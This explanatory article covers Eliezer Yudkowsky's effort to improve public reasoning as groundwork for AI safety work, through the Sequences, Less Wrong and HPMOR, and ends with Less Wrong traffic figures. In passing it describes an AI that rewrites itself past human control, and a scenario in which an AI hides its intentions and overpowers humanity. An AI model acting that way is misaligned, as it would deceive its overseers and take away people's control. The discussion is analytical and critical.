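# Teaching the public to reason better as preparation for AI: the rationalist outreach effort and its results

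## What was the plan, and what did AI have to do with it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. Starting in 2006, he wrote a long series of essays, and later a Harry Potter fan fiction, to teach ordinary readers to think more clearly. The people who gathered around this work became the rationalist community, a loose network of blogs, local groups and organisations that has little to do with the philosophical school called rationalism. Yudkowsky took up this teaching because he believed that advanced AI could destroy humanity and, after years of trying to win support for work on the problem, had come to see poor reasoning as a major obstacle.

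Yudkowsky says on his website that he has more than one role. He works on AI, and he also writes about rationality, by which he means applying two bodies of knowledge in life. The first is probability and decision theory, which provide formal rules for belief and choice. The second is the psychology of cognitive biases, which documents how people depart from those rules. He has no doctorate and works outside universities.

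Yudkowsky's work on AI starts from an idea that the statistician I. J. Good named the "intelligence explosion". A sufficiently capable AI could rewrite its own program and become more capable, which would make it better at the next rewrite, and so on until it far exceeded human ability. By then, people probably couldn't overrule it if its goals were bad for them. The AI risk that concerned Yudkowsky is the danger that such a system kills everyone or permanently takes control away from humanity. He used "friendly AI" to mean an AI whose goals would stay good for people as it modified itself, and "unfriendly AI" to mean one whose goals would not.

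He had not always worried about this. In *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*, he recalls that he first wanted to build any sort of AI as quickly as possible. He says he looked harder at the danger mainly because he felt he owed it to Brian Atkins and the others who were paying for the project. On his website, he tells visitors to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

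The organisation behind the effort is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The *Timeline of the rationality community*, a reference page that Issa Rice began, dates the founding to July 2000. The institute was small, spending around $500,000 a year according to notes by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who interviewed its staff in February 2011 (Karnofsky, 2011). The staff told him their mission was to ensure that somebody built a friendly AI before anybody built an unfriendly one.

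### From a mailing list to Less Wrong

Yudkowsky first argued directly about superintelligent AI on SL4, a mailing list that began in February 2000. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he was frustrated that its members could not think in ways that seemed obviously rational to him. He tried to teach people to use Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability that determines how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief, but that failed too. He then mostly stopped posting on the list to do AI safety research himself, but made less progress than he wanted. He decided to teach the reasoning skills that the research required until there was a culture that could sustain itself. That would free him to return to research while continuing to find and train new researchers.

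In a March 2009 essay, *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, Yudkowsky gave his own explanation, which has a different emphasis. He wrote that some causes need a little more rationality than usual before a person can see the point of them. He described the institute as an extreme example. "After years of bogging down I threw up my hands," he wrote, and he turned to "creating rationalists".

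The two accounts are compatible, but LessWrong's history is about readers who could do the research, while Yudkowsky's essay is about readers who might support it or at least view it favorably. Both were also written after the project had begun. Yudkowsky had been writing for more than two years by March 2009, and a motive given for a project already under way is weaker evidence than a plan from before it began.

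He explained in scattered remarks why AI in particular should need better reasoners. One reason is the size of the stakes. He wrote in the same essay that the human brain cannot grasp large stakes, so calling a cause the best in the world adds little to a listener's motivation and a good deal to the burden of proof. Another reason is that mistakes are hard to detect quickly. He said in the video answers that very few people can work on a problem where they do not find out immediately whether they were wrong. A programmer can see a mistake when the program crashes, but someone reasoning about a machine that nobody has built has only the quality of the reasoning to rely on.

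The teaching began on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) summarizes its theme as how to come to hold truer beliefs despite one's biases, including wishful thinking and overconfidence. An early snapshot of the site listed some twenty contributors, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but Hanson and Yudkowsky were the main ones. Yudkowsky wrote roughly one post a day, and those posts became the Sequences, which his institute published as a book in 2015. The blog also carried open argument about AI, including a long debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion in November and December 2008.

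Less Wrong followed a few months later. A test version went live on 26 February 2009, and on 5 March the site opened to posts from its users, who could vote each other's contributions up or down. It started with Yudkowsky's old posts. The site described itself as a "community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality", as quoted on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who use evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good). The *Timeline* lists, among its entries still to be written, a ban on discussing the institute and friendly AI at the start of Less Wrong. So although Yudkowsky founded the site partly for the sake of AI, its users seem to have been barred from discussing the subject at first.

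### A course that never mentions its target

On 12 March 2009, a week after users could first post, Yudkowsky published *Raising the Sanity Waterline*. The sanity waterline is his metaphor for the general level of reasoning in a society. As the water rises, it covers false beliefs that now stand above it. His example of such a belief was religion. The essay does not mention AI.

Yudkowsky argued that religion was a symptom. If every trace of it vanished tomorrow, people would still have the habits of thought that had made it possible, which he considered the larger failure. He compared religion to the canary that miners took underground. A dead canary is a sign of bad air, and throwing it out doesn't improve the air. He did think religion's direct harms should be fought directly, and he put that ahead of religion's use as an indicator. But if the well-known atheist writers of the day won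 completely, he wrote, the real work of rationalists would be just beginning.

Next is a thought experiment about a course that teaches general methods of reasoning, all of them true and useful, and causes its students to lose their religion. The teacher may not mention religion or obviously hint at it, and every example must come from real cases unrelated to it. Five years later, a survey compares the share of students who have dropped their religion with the share in a control group. Even the slightest move against religion in the classroom would invalidate the experiment.

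Yudkowsky lists material he had already written that could fill such a course. The rules of evidence and Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, need no religious examples. He could use discarded science such as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, to illustrate answers that sound like explanations but explain nothing. He admits that "Dark Side Epistemology", his term for the bad rules of thinking that people adopt to protect a falsehood, would be hard to teach without religion, and he suggests filming the interrogation of a snake-oil salesman. He also concedes that the existing essays, the Sequences, sometimes mention religion. They were therefore raw material for the imagined course, and a test of their readers could not have met his conditions.

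His argument ends with scientists. A religious scientist, he reasons, cannot be applying an explicit understanding of what counts as evidence and why, or of why those rules still apply when the subject is tooth fairies. He says a four-credit undergraduate course with no prerequisites could introduce nearly all of this, yet two Nobel laureates, the chemist Richard Smalley and the game theorist Robert Aumann, had evidently not taken it. If all their colleagues had taken the course, he argues, those colleagues would have corrected the two men or felt too much pity and concern to let them win the prize. He concludes that the waterline is very low even among top scientists.

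Aumann's case casts doubt on the remedy. He proved a famous theorem on how ideal Bayesian reasoners must come to agree, so he understood the mathematics of belief, yet he didn't apply it to a large part of his life. Yudkowsky calls him the "scary" example, perhaps for that reason. A course in the formal rules could likewise teach students better methods of reasoning without changing their beliefs. The plan works only if they make a habit of using those methods on subjects the course didn't cover.

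Yudkowsky also does not say how the control group in his imagined survey would be chosen. If students choose the course for themselves, those who already have doubts may be the most likely to enrol, and the gap five years on would reflect who enrolled as well as what they learned. This self-selection is a far greater problem for a public website, where nobody assigns the reading. The survey counts conclusions, so a fall in belief is a success only for someone who already takes religion to be false. This becomes a serious difficulty when the subject is AI risk, because in 2009 nobody could look up the right answer about AI. A class that came to share Yudkowsky's view might have reasoned its way there or might have picked up his opinion. His rule against hinting at the conclusion, which is the best part of the design, is a partial defence against the second possibility.

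### One task for many causes

AI comes into the argument in *Common Interest*, which Yudkowsky posted on 29 March 2009, seventeen days after the waterline essay. He calls it "a not-so-hidden agenda of Less Wrong" that many causes benefit when rationality spreads. His examples include atheism, his own institute, and marijuana legalisation, which would benefit if people were more aware of their own motives and more moved by inconvenient facts.

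He therefore proposed that causes share the work. Each could send its supporters to the same standard material on reasoning and spread a little rationality on the side. Most of the people the atheists taught would never do anything for marijuana reform, and vice versa, but each movement would benefit somewhat from the other's effort. Yudkowsky wrote that not all the rationalists he created would take an interest in his own project either, and that this was fine because nobody can capture all the value they create.

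The plan required supporters of a cause to keep quiet about it while talking about rationality, "even though it is the best cause ever". They also had to stop treating other causes as rivals for a fixed supply of rationalists, because Yudkowsky expected the supply to grow. In support, he argued that donors keep money in separate mental accounts and like to spread their gifts, so hearing of another cause may raise the total they give. He also passed on a remark by the incoming president of an organisation he did not name. The organisation had had little luck telling people that its work was the best thing they could do, whereas the X Prize Foundation did very well with rich individuals by offering them a cool thing to do. Anyone who wanted to fight over which cause deserved top priority could do so in a specialised forum. A group that took rationalists from the common pool but refused to share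 its own would no longer be mentioned in the common material.

When MinibearRex reposted the essay in a later series of reruns, a reader objected to the truce on criticism. The reader argued that someone who thinks their project is the best is rational to promote it and to say what is wrong with the others, and that a truce is just what somebody with a bad project would propose. The objection has some merit, because a norm against comparing causes is odd on a site for weighing evidence, though Yudkowsky's separate forum partly answers it.

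The first premise has a larger gap. Better reasoning helps a cause only if the case for it is good. Yudkowsky allowed for readers who would learn to reason well and then work on something else, but in this essay he did not allow for the possibility that such readers might examine the argument about AI and find it weak. That omission is natural for someone sure of the argument, but anyone judging the plan from outside has to keep the possibility open.

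### The public and the nine people

Yudkowsky's two essays of March 2009 are about society at large. In the first he asks what would raise "the general waterline of sanity", and in the second he hopes for readers who could see the case for a cause at least as "a supportive bystander". He gives the public a modest role, mostly as donors, helpers and sympathetic onlookers. Neither essay mentions governments or the regulation of AI.

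Yudkowsky described a much narrower aim in the video answers released in *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, which dates the filming to 11 December 2009. Asked what readers could do to help save the human race, he said it came down, metaphorically, to "nine people and a brain in a box in a basement", and that everything else fed into that. Journal papers, he said, would help by attracting money or by leading a very intelligent person to choose AI over string theory. At that time he had one main collaborator on friendly AI, Marcello Herreshoff, and he said he knew of nobody else who could take over the project if a meteorite hit him.

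Later statements from the institute support this. In February 2011 its staff told Karnofsky that one broad category of their work was "evangelism", meaning getting more people interested and laying the groundwork for a team that would build a friendly AI. They also said that Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into marketable books on rationality. A commenter in the Less Wrong thread *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?* wrote that Yudkowsky had blogged for years "in part to recruit". In October 2013, in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, MIRI's representatives said that community-building and rationality training had been part of its work for most of its history. By then other groups had taken over these activities, including the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops.

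Both aims were present in 2009, and they conflicted more than the essays suggest. Yudkowsky did not want a crowd working on friendly AI. He said in the video answers that if the subject became a fashionable cause and drew billions of dollars, the money would "go off a cliff and probably produce anti-science", and prestigious people would drown out the sane ones. He also thought that a full understanding of how to build such a system had to stay within a group small enough to have no defectors, since one person with that knowledge could throw together a cruder AI and destroy the world. These views were barely compatible with seeking a public of supportive bystanders, and he would have been alarmed if the public had taken up AI as its great cause.

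The teaching was also an end in itself. Another reader asked Yudkowsky what he would do if he learned for certain that Robin Hanson was right and he was wrong. Yudkowsky instead considered what he would do if he learned that he could contribute nothing to friendly AI, and said he would probably spend most of his effort on "pushing human rationality". An effort to improve public reasoning might have existed without the worry about AI, though it would probably have looked different and had less money.

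### Teaching, recruiting and direct advocacy

Someone who has read Less Wrong for years and now fears advanced AI could have come to that fear in at least three ways. The first is teaching, which is what the waterline metaphor describes. The essays may have taught the reader to weigh evidence better, and the reader then studied the arguments about AI and found them strong. The second is recruiting, which gathers good reasoners in one place without producing more of them. The reader may have already thought in this style, liked the site immediately, and found friends there and perhaps a job. The third is direct advocacy. The reader may have seen an argument that AI could kill everyone, on the same blog as the lessons in probability, and believed it. This would work in much the same way on a site with no lessons.

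The three can mix in one person, and the resulting reader looks the same in every case. Yudkowsky's own report on his progress shows how easy it is to confuse them. When readers asked in 2009 how he rated his attempt to create rationalists, he described a recent meeting on a hard problem where feedback was slow. Some people went straight to complicated policy proposals, while the rationalists held off and broke the problem into parts. He thought the difference was obvious, and it may well have been. But people who already like breaking problems into parts would also enjoy reading a thousand pages about it, so the story doesn't show whether the essays changed these rationalists or attracted them. He knew what better evidence would look like. When asked in the same session about teaching rationality to children, he said the first step would be to try different approaches and test which one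 works.

### The plan as a chain

The 2009 reasoning, applied to the general public, amounts to a chain of five steps. Yudkowsky did not set it out this way in either essay, and the last step is broader than anything he described there because it includes governments and companies as well as donors.

| Link | What would count as success | What could pass for success |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Material that teaches general reasoning and is open to anyone | A large body of writing that only makes sense to people who already share its outlook |
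| Reach people | Readers in large numbers, including many who did not already think this way | Heavy traffic from a narrow group of enthusiasts |
| Improve their reasoning | Readers who reason better than similar people who did not read, on subjects the essays never covered | Readers who were good reasoners before they arrived |
| Reach a sound view of AI risk | Better reasoners who judge the evidence on AI for themselves and take the danger as seriously as it deserves | Readers who repeat the author's opinion |
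| Act on that view | Decisions by the public, companies or governments that they would not otherwise have made | Concern that has other causes, or that never changes a decision |

The third link is the easiest to test in principle. One measure is calibration, or how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. When a well-calibrated person is 70 percent confident in each of a set of claims, about 70 percent of them turn out true. The fourth link has no comparable measure. "Sound" cannot simply mean agreement with Yudkowsky, because a careful reader might study all the evidence and settle on a lower risk than he did. The nearest available test is whether people with a proven record of good judgement take AI risk more seriously than others do, or come to do so after studying it. Even that test would not establish whether they are right.

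Finding a few researchers requires much less of this. The writing has to exist, and the right handful of people have to come across it. They may have reasoned well before reading it, in which case the third link is unnecessary, and the rest of society doesn't have to change. Less Wrong could therefore have found those researchers without improving the public's reasoning at all.

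## How were the essays, the fan fiction and the blogs meant to teach?

Yudkowsky and the writers around him put a great deal of material online, nearly all of it free. Publishing it is the only step in the plan that nobody disputes. It is harder to tell whether they designed the material to do what the plan required.

### Beliefs that have to predict something

The Sequences come closest to the course that Yudkowsky imagined in his waterline essay. The published edition, *Rationality*, has more than three hundred essays, and many each argue for a single habit of thought, using stories and small puzzles. An early one, *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, starts from the old question of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One person says yes because the air vibrates, and another says no because nobody hears it. Yudkowsky gives them a sound recorder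 and points out that both expect to hear the same thing when they play it back, so they disagree only about what the word "sound" means.

Yudkowsky's rule is that a belief should help people predict what they will experience. Some beliefs do so indirectly. Nobody can see that gravity accelerates objects at 9.8 metres per second per second, but someone who knows this, and knows that a building is about 120 metres tall, can predict that a bowling ball will take five seconds to fall from the roof. By contrast, a student might learn from a professor that Wulky Wilkinsen, an invented novelist, is "retropositional", as his "alienated resublimation" proves. The student can pass the quiz and still have no idea what to expect in the novels. Yudkowsky advises readers to ask what a belief rules out, and to drop it if it rules out nothing.

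Yudkowsky applies the same rule to the reader's own explanations in "Your Strength as a Rationalist". A clever person can usually explain how any piece of news fits what they already thought. He sees this as a weakness, since someone who can explain every outcome equally well doesn't know which one to expect. He wants readers to catch the slight feeling that a story doesn't fit, and to suspect that either the story or their picture of the world is wrong. He calls this noticing confusion, and it's hard to practise because the feeling is faint and goes away once the reader patches up an explanation.

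### Bayes's theorem and the mammogram

Bayes's theorem supplies the arithmetic for these habits. Let H be a hypothesis, ¬H the claim that it is false, and E a piece of evidence. P(H|E) is the probability of H given E. In its probability form the theorem is:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) ÷ ( P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|¬H) × P(¬H) )

Yudkowsky's *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem* teaches the theorem with a problem about breast cancer screening. One percent of women screened at age forty have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80 percent of the women who have cancer and for 9.6 percent of those who don't. The reader has to work out how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer.

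He works it out by counting people. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 also test positive. So 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive have cancer, or about 7.8 percent. The formula gives the same result: 0.80 × 0.01 is 0.008, 0.096 × 0.99 is about 0.095, and 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.095) is about 0.078.

In the studies that Yudkowsky cites, only about 15 percent of doctors got the problem right. Most put the figure between 70 and 80 percent. They had replaced the initial 1 percent with the 80 percent instead of adjusting the 1 percent upward. When researchers gave the problem as counts of people in each group, 46 percent of doctors got it right. Yudkowsky therefore relies on counts and pictures, and the original web version of the essay also had many interactive elements.

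The theorem also has an odds form, which is easier to use in one's head:

P(H|E) ÷ P(¬H|E) = ( P(H) ÷ P(¬H) ) × ( P(E|H) ÷ P(E|¬H) )

The last term is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the evidence turns up when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. For the mammogram it is 80 ÷ 9.6, or about 8.3. The woman's odds of having cancer start at 1 to 99, so a positive result moves them to 8.3 to 99, which is again about 7.8 percent. If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, a second positive would multiply the odds by 8.3 again and raise her probability of cancer to about 41 percent. A theory that fits every outcome equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no outcome changes its odds, which is the mathematical version of a belief that doesn't "pay rent."

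A negative mammogram also changes the estimate, lowering the woman's chance of cancer from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent. Across everyone screened, the few large rises and the many small falls average out to the original 1 percent. Yudkowsky explains the general rule in "Conservation of Expected Evidence", which says that if one result would make a person more confident, the opposite result has to make them less confident. Anyone who expects to become more convinced whatever the result has made a mistake.

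That mistake is typical of motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to believe what they already want to believe. Motivated reasoning is the main subject of *How to Actually Change Your Mind*, the second of the six books in *Rationality*. Yudkowsky describes people who treat arguments as soldiers, so that admitting a flaw in an argument for their own side feels like treachery. He advises teachers who need political examples to take them from the distant past, where fewer readers have a side. In "Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People", he worries that readers who learn a list of biases from lessons like his own will find them mainly in opponents.

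The mammogram problem has a weakness as a lesson in practical reasoning. In *mammography problem from intro to bayes in my own words*, a Less Wrong user who had shadowed breast physicians reports that these doctors never face the question in that form. Under fixed guidelines, a suspicious screening leads to a biopsy, so nobody diagnoses cancer from a mammogram alone. Doctors can fail the puzzle and still treat patients sensibly, and a reader could presumably master it without reasoning any better at work. Yudkowsky himself repeats the standard finding that people struggle to learn Bayesian reasoning from a tutor and soon forget it, though he hoped a gentler explanation would do better.

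### Where the essays turn to AI

The first two books of *Rationality* are mostly about human error, though AI appears early as an example. In "Science as Attire", Yudkowsky says that it isn't scientific to dismiss superhuman AI merely because it sounds like science fiction. The main shift toward AI comes in the third book, *The Machine in the Ghost*. It opens with evolution, which produces intricate designs without a mind. People misunderstand evolution when they picture it as a person with kind intentions. The next group of essays covers what the book's contents page calls "minds and goal-directed systems at their most general", including machines.

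By then the reader has learned most of what the argument about AI risk needs. Someone who has accepted that evolution isn't kind will more readily accept that a capable machine might not be either. In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Yudkowsky imagines a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user wants his mother far away from a burning building, and an explosion that throws her body clear would satisfy the request. An AI's designers face the same problem, because the machine has no reason to protect anything they forget to specify. "No Universally Compelling Arguments" argues that no argument persuades every possible mind. A very intelligent machine therefore wouldn't necessarily work out the right goals for itself, and one with a bad goal may understand human morality perfectly well and not act on it.

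In the fourth book's long series on quantum physics, Yudkowsky uses a dispute among physicists to argue that careful reasoning can reach the right answer before experiment settles the matter. Two of the essays that follow are called "The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?" and "Faster Than Science". The case for worrying about a machine that nobody had built depends on the same claim. This is the riskiest lesson in the book for a general reader, because people with bad theories also believe that they have reasoned ahead of the evidence.

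Bayes's theorem is less helpful for judging the risk from AI than its prominence suggests. Yudkowsky notes that three studies could supply the three numbers needed for the mammogram problem. No study can do the same for AI, because nobody can count the civilisations that built superhuman AI and see how many survived. Two careful people who start from very different estimates can therefore apply the theorem correctly and still disagree about AI.

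Some lessons count against Yudkowsky's conclusion. In "Burdensome Details" he warns that every detail added to a story makes it less likely, however vivid the story becomes. A sceptic can apply this warning to a scenario in which an AI improves itself, hides its intentions and then overpowers humanity, since it has several such details. The usual defence is that many routes lead to the same disaster, so the danger doesn't depend on any one of them. The essays prepare a reader to argue either side, which is a point in their favour.

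Yudkowsky set a rule against hinting for his imagined course, but the Sequences break it. They teach general reasoning, then apply it to AI, and he supplies the conclusion himself.

### A vanishing stain and three numbers

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) teaches through plot. Yudkowsky published it in instalments from 28 February 2010 to March 2015, and it has 122 chapters and about 660,000 words, according to its entry in Fanlore, a fan-written encyclopedia. In this version, Harry's aunt has married a professor of biochemistry, and Harry enters the wizarding world with a scientific education and a great deal of confidence.

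Chapter 8 shows the method well. On the train to school, Harry gives Hermione Granger a fizzy drink and startles her into spilling it on her new robes. He snaps his fingers and the stain disappears. He admits that the snap was a trick and challenges her to find out what really happened. Hermione guesses that a charm keeps the robes clean. She pours a little of the drink on Harry's robes and predicts that the stain will vanish. It does, but Harry tells her that her guess is wrong.

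Harry won't explain why until Hermione has played a game based on the 2-4-6 task, a well-known psychology experiment. He has written down a rule that some sets of three numbers obey, and 2-4-6 is one of them. She may propose as many sets as she likes, and he will say yes or no to each. She tries 4-6-8, then 10-12-14, then 1-3-5, then −3, −1, 1. Every answer is yes, so she announces that the numbers go up by two. Harry warns her that only one adult in five gets this right. She tries 2-5-8 and 10-20-30, gets two more yeses, and concludes that the numbers go up by equal steps. The rule on the paper is any three numbers in increasing order.

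The reader has the same information as Hermione throughout and can easily make the same guess. Only after the guess does Harry name the mistake as "positive bias", the habit of testing cases that should succeed if one's theory is right and neglecting cases that should fail. The term is also the chapter's title, so an alert reader has had a warning. Harry is slightly unfair to Hermione when he says that she never tried a set that ought to get a no. On her first theory 2-5-8 should have failed, and she found out the theory was wrong by trying it. Her mistake was not testing her second theory in the same way, for instance with 1-2-10.

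Hermione then returns to the stain. If the charm is on the robes, the drink should not vanish when poured on the floor. She pours some there and it vanishes, so the charm must be on the drink. This is a better lesson than a definition of positive bias would be, because she applies an idea from a number game to a practical puzzle. The whole plan depended on readers applying ideas in this way. But here they only read her solution, which is easier than finding one themselves.

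Near the end of the serial, Yudkowsky stopped the story with Harry in mortal danger and invited readers to find a way out, using only powers that Harry already had. He reminded them that they had hours to think and told them to hold off on proposing solutions, which is the title of one of his essays. Many readers sent in answers. In his preface he had promised that the book's mysteries were "solvable, and meant to be solved". A reader who tries to solve them gets practice, and a later chapter shows whether the guess was right.

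Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* draws on the Sequences throughout. It has chapter titles such as "Belief in Belief" and "Noticing Confusion", which readers of the essays would recognise. In one emergency, Harry runs through a mental checklist that includes asking what he notices he is confused about. In a note, Yudkowsky told readers to visit Less Wrong and read the Sequences, "the true existence of which this fic is but a shadow", beginning with *How to Actually Change Your Mind*.

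Harry is an awkward model. In chapter 8 he also boasts of having terrified a timid boy on the station platform, and he defends himself with a short lecture on consequentialism, the view that only an act's results make it right or wrong. Yudkowsky's preface warns that not everything Harry does is wise. In Gretta's interview with him about the characters, *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore* (2025), Yudkowsky described Harry as himself at eighteen with all the brakes taken off. Harry's flaws make the story livelier, but a reader new to the subject has to work out which of his speeches are meant as lessons and which show those flaws.

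### Was it a recruiting tool?

404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic*, an article about Emmett Shear's brief time as head of OpenAI in 2023, states that Yudkowsky wrote HPMOR "explicitly as a recruiting tool". The article gives no source for this, and it says elsewhere that he wrote the book to expose people to rational thinking. Vice's headline, *Could a Harry Potter Fan Fiction Author Be Spearheading the New Dianetics?*, compared the book to the founding text of Scientology.

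Yudkowsky used the book to promote his causes. He asked readers to recommend it to "help spread rationality". His notes, according to Fanlore, advertised his institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, and the preface mentioned job openings at a related nonprofit. He also published chapters sooner when donations to the institute reached a target. When someone offered $10,000, he asked for the donor's name so he could work out how close the total was to the next threshold. Some fans of the original novels resented this, and in 2011 one accused him of seeking converts to an apocalyptic cult and wanting their money.

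After finishing HPMOR, Yudkowsky himself described it as "a wacky fanfiction I was doing in my downtime" and regretted having come to take it so seriously. He was explaining why his writing had slowed down, so the remark doesn't rule out a larger purpose. An online index to the blog Astral Codex Ten mentions such a purpose in its entry *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. In a passage there, the writer, apparently the blog's author, jokes that Yudkowsky had decided the best way to "something something AI safety" was to write Harry Potter fan fiction. He wrote this about fifteen years after the decision and admits that he doubted the idea at the time.

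404 Media's word "explicitly" is therefore too strong. Yudkowsky openly wanted the story to bring people to his essays, and he used its popularity to raise money and advertise jobs, but these statements don't show that he set out in 2010 to find AI researchers. A book can still recruit people without its author planning it, and its plot hardly needs to mention AI. HPMOR mentions AI in passing, as when Harry bargains with the Sorting Hat and compares this to negotiating with an artificial intelligence. The links around the story did far more than these mentions to connect it to Yudkowsky's cause.

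### Blogs and books for people outside the community

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had written for Less Wrong, started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2013 and moved to a new site, Astral Codex Ten, in 2021. Yudkowsky usually starts with a principle and looks for examples, while Alexander more often starts with something people are already arguing about, such as antidepressants or the minimum wage, and draws the principle from the argument. Readers who come for the topic can follow along with little of the Sequences' vocabulary.

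Alexander's essay *Beware the Man of One Study* (2014) is typical. He asks the reader to imagine a drug that works slightly. Many teams test it, and because of chance and differences in method, some find a large benefit, most find a small one and a few find harm. Anyone who wants to praise or condemn the drug can then cite a genuine study. The same happens with the minimum wage, he says, where each political side has respectable papers to cite. He wants readers to look at the whole body of research before giving weight to any single result. Yudkowsky warns against selective evidence in the Sequences, and Alexander makes the same point with almost no mathematics.

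Alexander also published yearly lists of predictions with a probability for each, and later scored them in public, so readers could see how often he was wrong. He argued directly about AI too. *AI Researchers on AI Risk* (2015) collected statements from scientists who took the danger seriously. Such advocacy for a view about AI would have no place in Yudkowsky's imagined course. Alexander's regular readers got both the teaching and the advocacy from the same trusted author, much as readers of the Sequences did.

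Julia Galef, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, came closer to the pure form of the plan in *The Scout Mindset* (2021). She contrasts a soldier, who defends the beliefs they already hold, with a scout, who wants an accurate map even when it shows bad news. The contrast puts Yudkowsky's idea of motivated reasoning in ordinary language. The book also gives readers short tests to try on themselves. In one, a person facing a hard decision imagines that a stranger has just taken over their life and asks what the stranger would do. Galef's example is the heads of the chip maker Intel, who used that question to see that they should leave the memory business. AI plays little part in the book.

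The British science journalist Tom Chivers took nearly the opposite approach in *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), whose readers know its subject from the cover. He explains Bayes's theorem and cognitive bias to people who have never heard of Less Wrong, but he does so while reporting on the rationalists and their fear of AI.

### Length, density and the readers who stayed

Few people will read three hundred essays or a 660,000-word novel unless they already enjoy such writing. Yudkowsky seems to have accepted this, since his preface to HPMOR tells readers who still don't like it after chapter 10 to give up. That is sensible advice about entertainment, but anyone who wanted to raise the general level of reasoning in a society would want to keep those readers.

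The writing also flatters a particular sort of reader. Harry tells Hermione that he knows calculus, Bayesian probability and "a lot of cognitive science", and lists the books he has read. The Sorting Hat's joke about self-awareness works best for people who know *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book on minds and mathematics. Some of the essays have titles such as "Tsuyoku Naritai!" and "Thou Art Godshatter". The mammography essay opens by jokingly promising the reader, "Soon you will be one of us." The programmer Jeff Atwood joined in the joke when he passed the puzzle on to his readers under the title *An Initiate of the Bayesian Conspiracy*. People who like secret societies of clever people will enjoy this, but others may decide that the site isn't meant for them.

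Some of the material was difficult even by these standards. Yudkowsky (2008), in *(The Cartoon Guide to) Lob's Theorem*, explained a result in mathematical logic and then asked anyone who thought the world could use more rationality to blog the page. His "Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation" is for readers who already understand Bayes's theorem well, and he sends everyone else to the introductory essay first.

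Yudkowsky wrote at such length because of what he called inferential distance, the number of steps between what a listener already accepts and what the speaker wants to explain. He thinks people badly underestimate this distance because our ancestors lived in small groups where everyone knew much the same things and one step was usually enough. A modern expert therefore tends to explain only the last step, and the listener, who lacks the earlier ones, concludes that the expert is talking nonsense. On this view, someone who hears in a single sentence that AI may kill everyone will naturally dismiss the claim, so the explanation has to begin much further back.

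The Sequences themselves contain another defence of their length. Almost any of the essays can be summarised in two sentences, and Less Wrong users have written such summaries. But a reader who learns only the summary may end up like the student who learned to call a novelist "retropositional", able to repeat the right words without expecting anything different from the world. Repeating an idea across medicine, physics and politics at least gives readers a chance to see that it applies to more than one subject.

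This defence is persuasive for people who keep reading, but it does little for everyone else. The special vocabulary also weakens it, since "updating" and "noticing confusion" can become passwords as easily as "retropositional" can. HPMOR was one attempt to get round the problem. Moore (2015), writing for the website Clearer Thinking, recommended it to people who found cognitive biases and statistics dry. But one reader quoted on Fanlore skimmed whenever a character began to lecture, and so presumably skipped the lessons. The writer Derek Sivers, in his notes on it, complained that it often drones on and gave it six out of ten, though he also felt it improving his thinking.

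## How many people read it, and who were they?

Traffic records for Less Wrong go back to its first test day. In *LessWrong analytics post*, Rice shared daily figures that someone else had compiled. In March 2009, the month of the waterline essay, the site had about 58,000 sessions, or roughly 1,900 a day. In April 2011 it had about 188,000 sessions and 744,000 page views.

These figures count sessions, or single visits, rather than people. The April 2011 total of 188,000 sessions could have come from about 6,000 people visiting once a day or from 188,000 people visiting once each. The number of readers was probably somewhere in between, but the file doesn't have enough information for a narrower estimate.

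A surge in traffic in late September 2010 gives some idea of how casual visitors used the site. On 29 September it had 40,229 sessions, nearly ten times its usual number. These averaged 1.3 pages each, against 3.5 on 25 September, just before the surge began, so at least two thirds of them must have ended after a single page. The three heaviest days of that week brought about 93,000 sessions in total. The site had averaged about 4,150 sessions a day from Monday to Saturday of the week before, and it averaged about 4,840 in the week beginning 4 October. The surge therefore raised later traffic by at most 700 visits a day, and some of those would have come anyway because traffic was already growing.

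In an appeal to donors, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs Less Wrong, called 2025 the site's biggest year. It cited Google Analytics, which recorded almost twice as many users as in previous years and about 65 percent more sessions and page views. The site had about 4.2 million unique users and 22 million page views in 2025. Since users grew faster than visits, the average user came less often and opened fewer pages than the year before. At the pace of April 2011, the site would have had about 9 million page views in a year, so page views rose to only about two and a half times that level in fourteen years.

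The count of "unique users" overstates the number of readers, because someone who reads on a phone and a laptop usually appears as two users, as does someone who clears their browser's cookies. The count may also include automated visitors. Users in 2025 may not have come to learn about reasoning, because Less Wrong had by then become a major venue for writing about AI. Lightcone Infrastructure believes that chatbots send hundreds or thousands of people a day to the site by recommending it as one of the best places to talk about AI.

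Similarweb, a company that estimates traffic from outside, ranked the site 33,916th in the world in April 2026. It estimated that the average visit lasted three minutes and twenty seconds, enough time to read about 800 words at an ordinary speed. Many of Yudkowsky's essays are longer than that. It also estimated that about 45 percent of visits ended after one page. Some people stay for an hour, but these figures suggest that most visits were too short to teach much about reasoning.

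### The size of the audience beside a mass one

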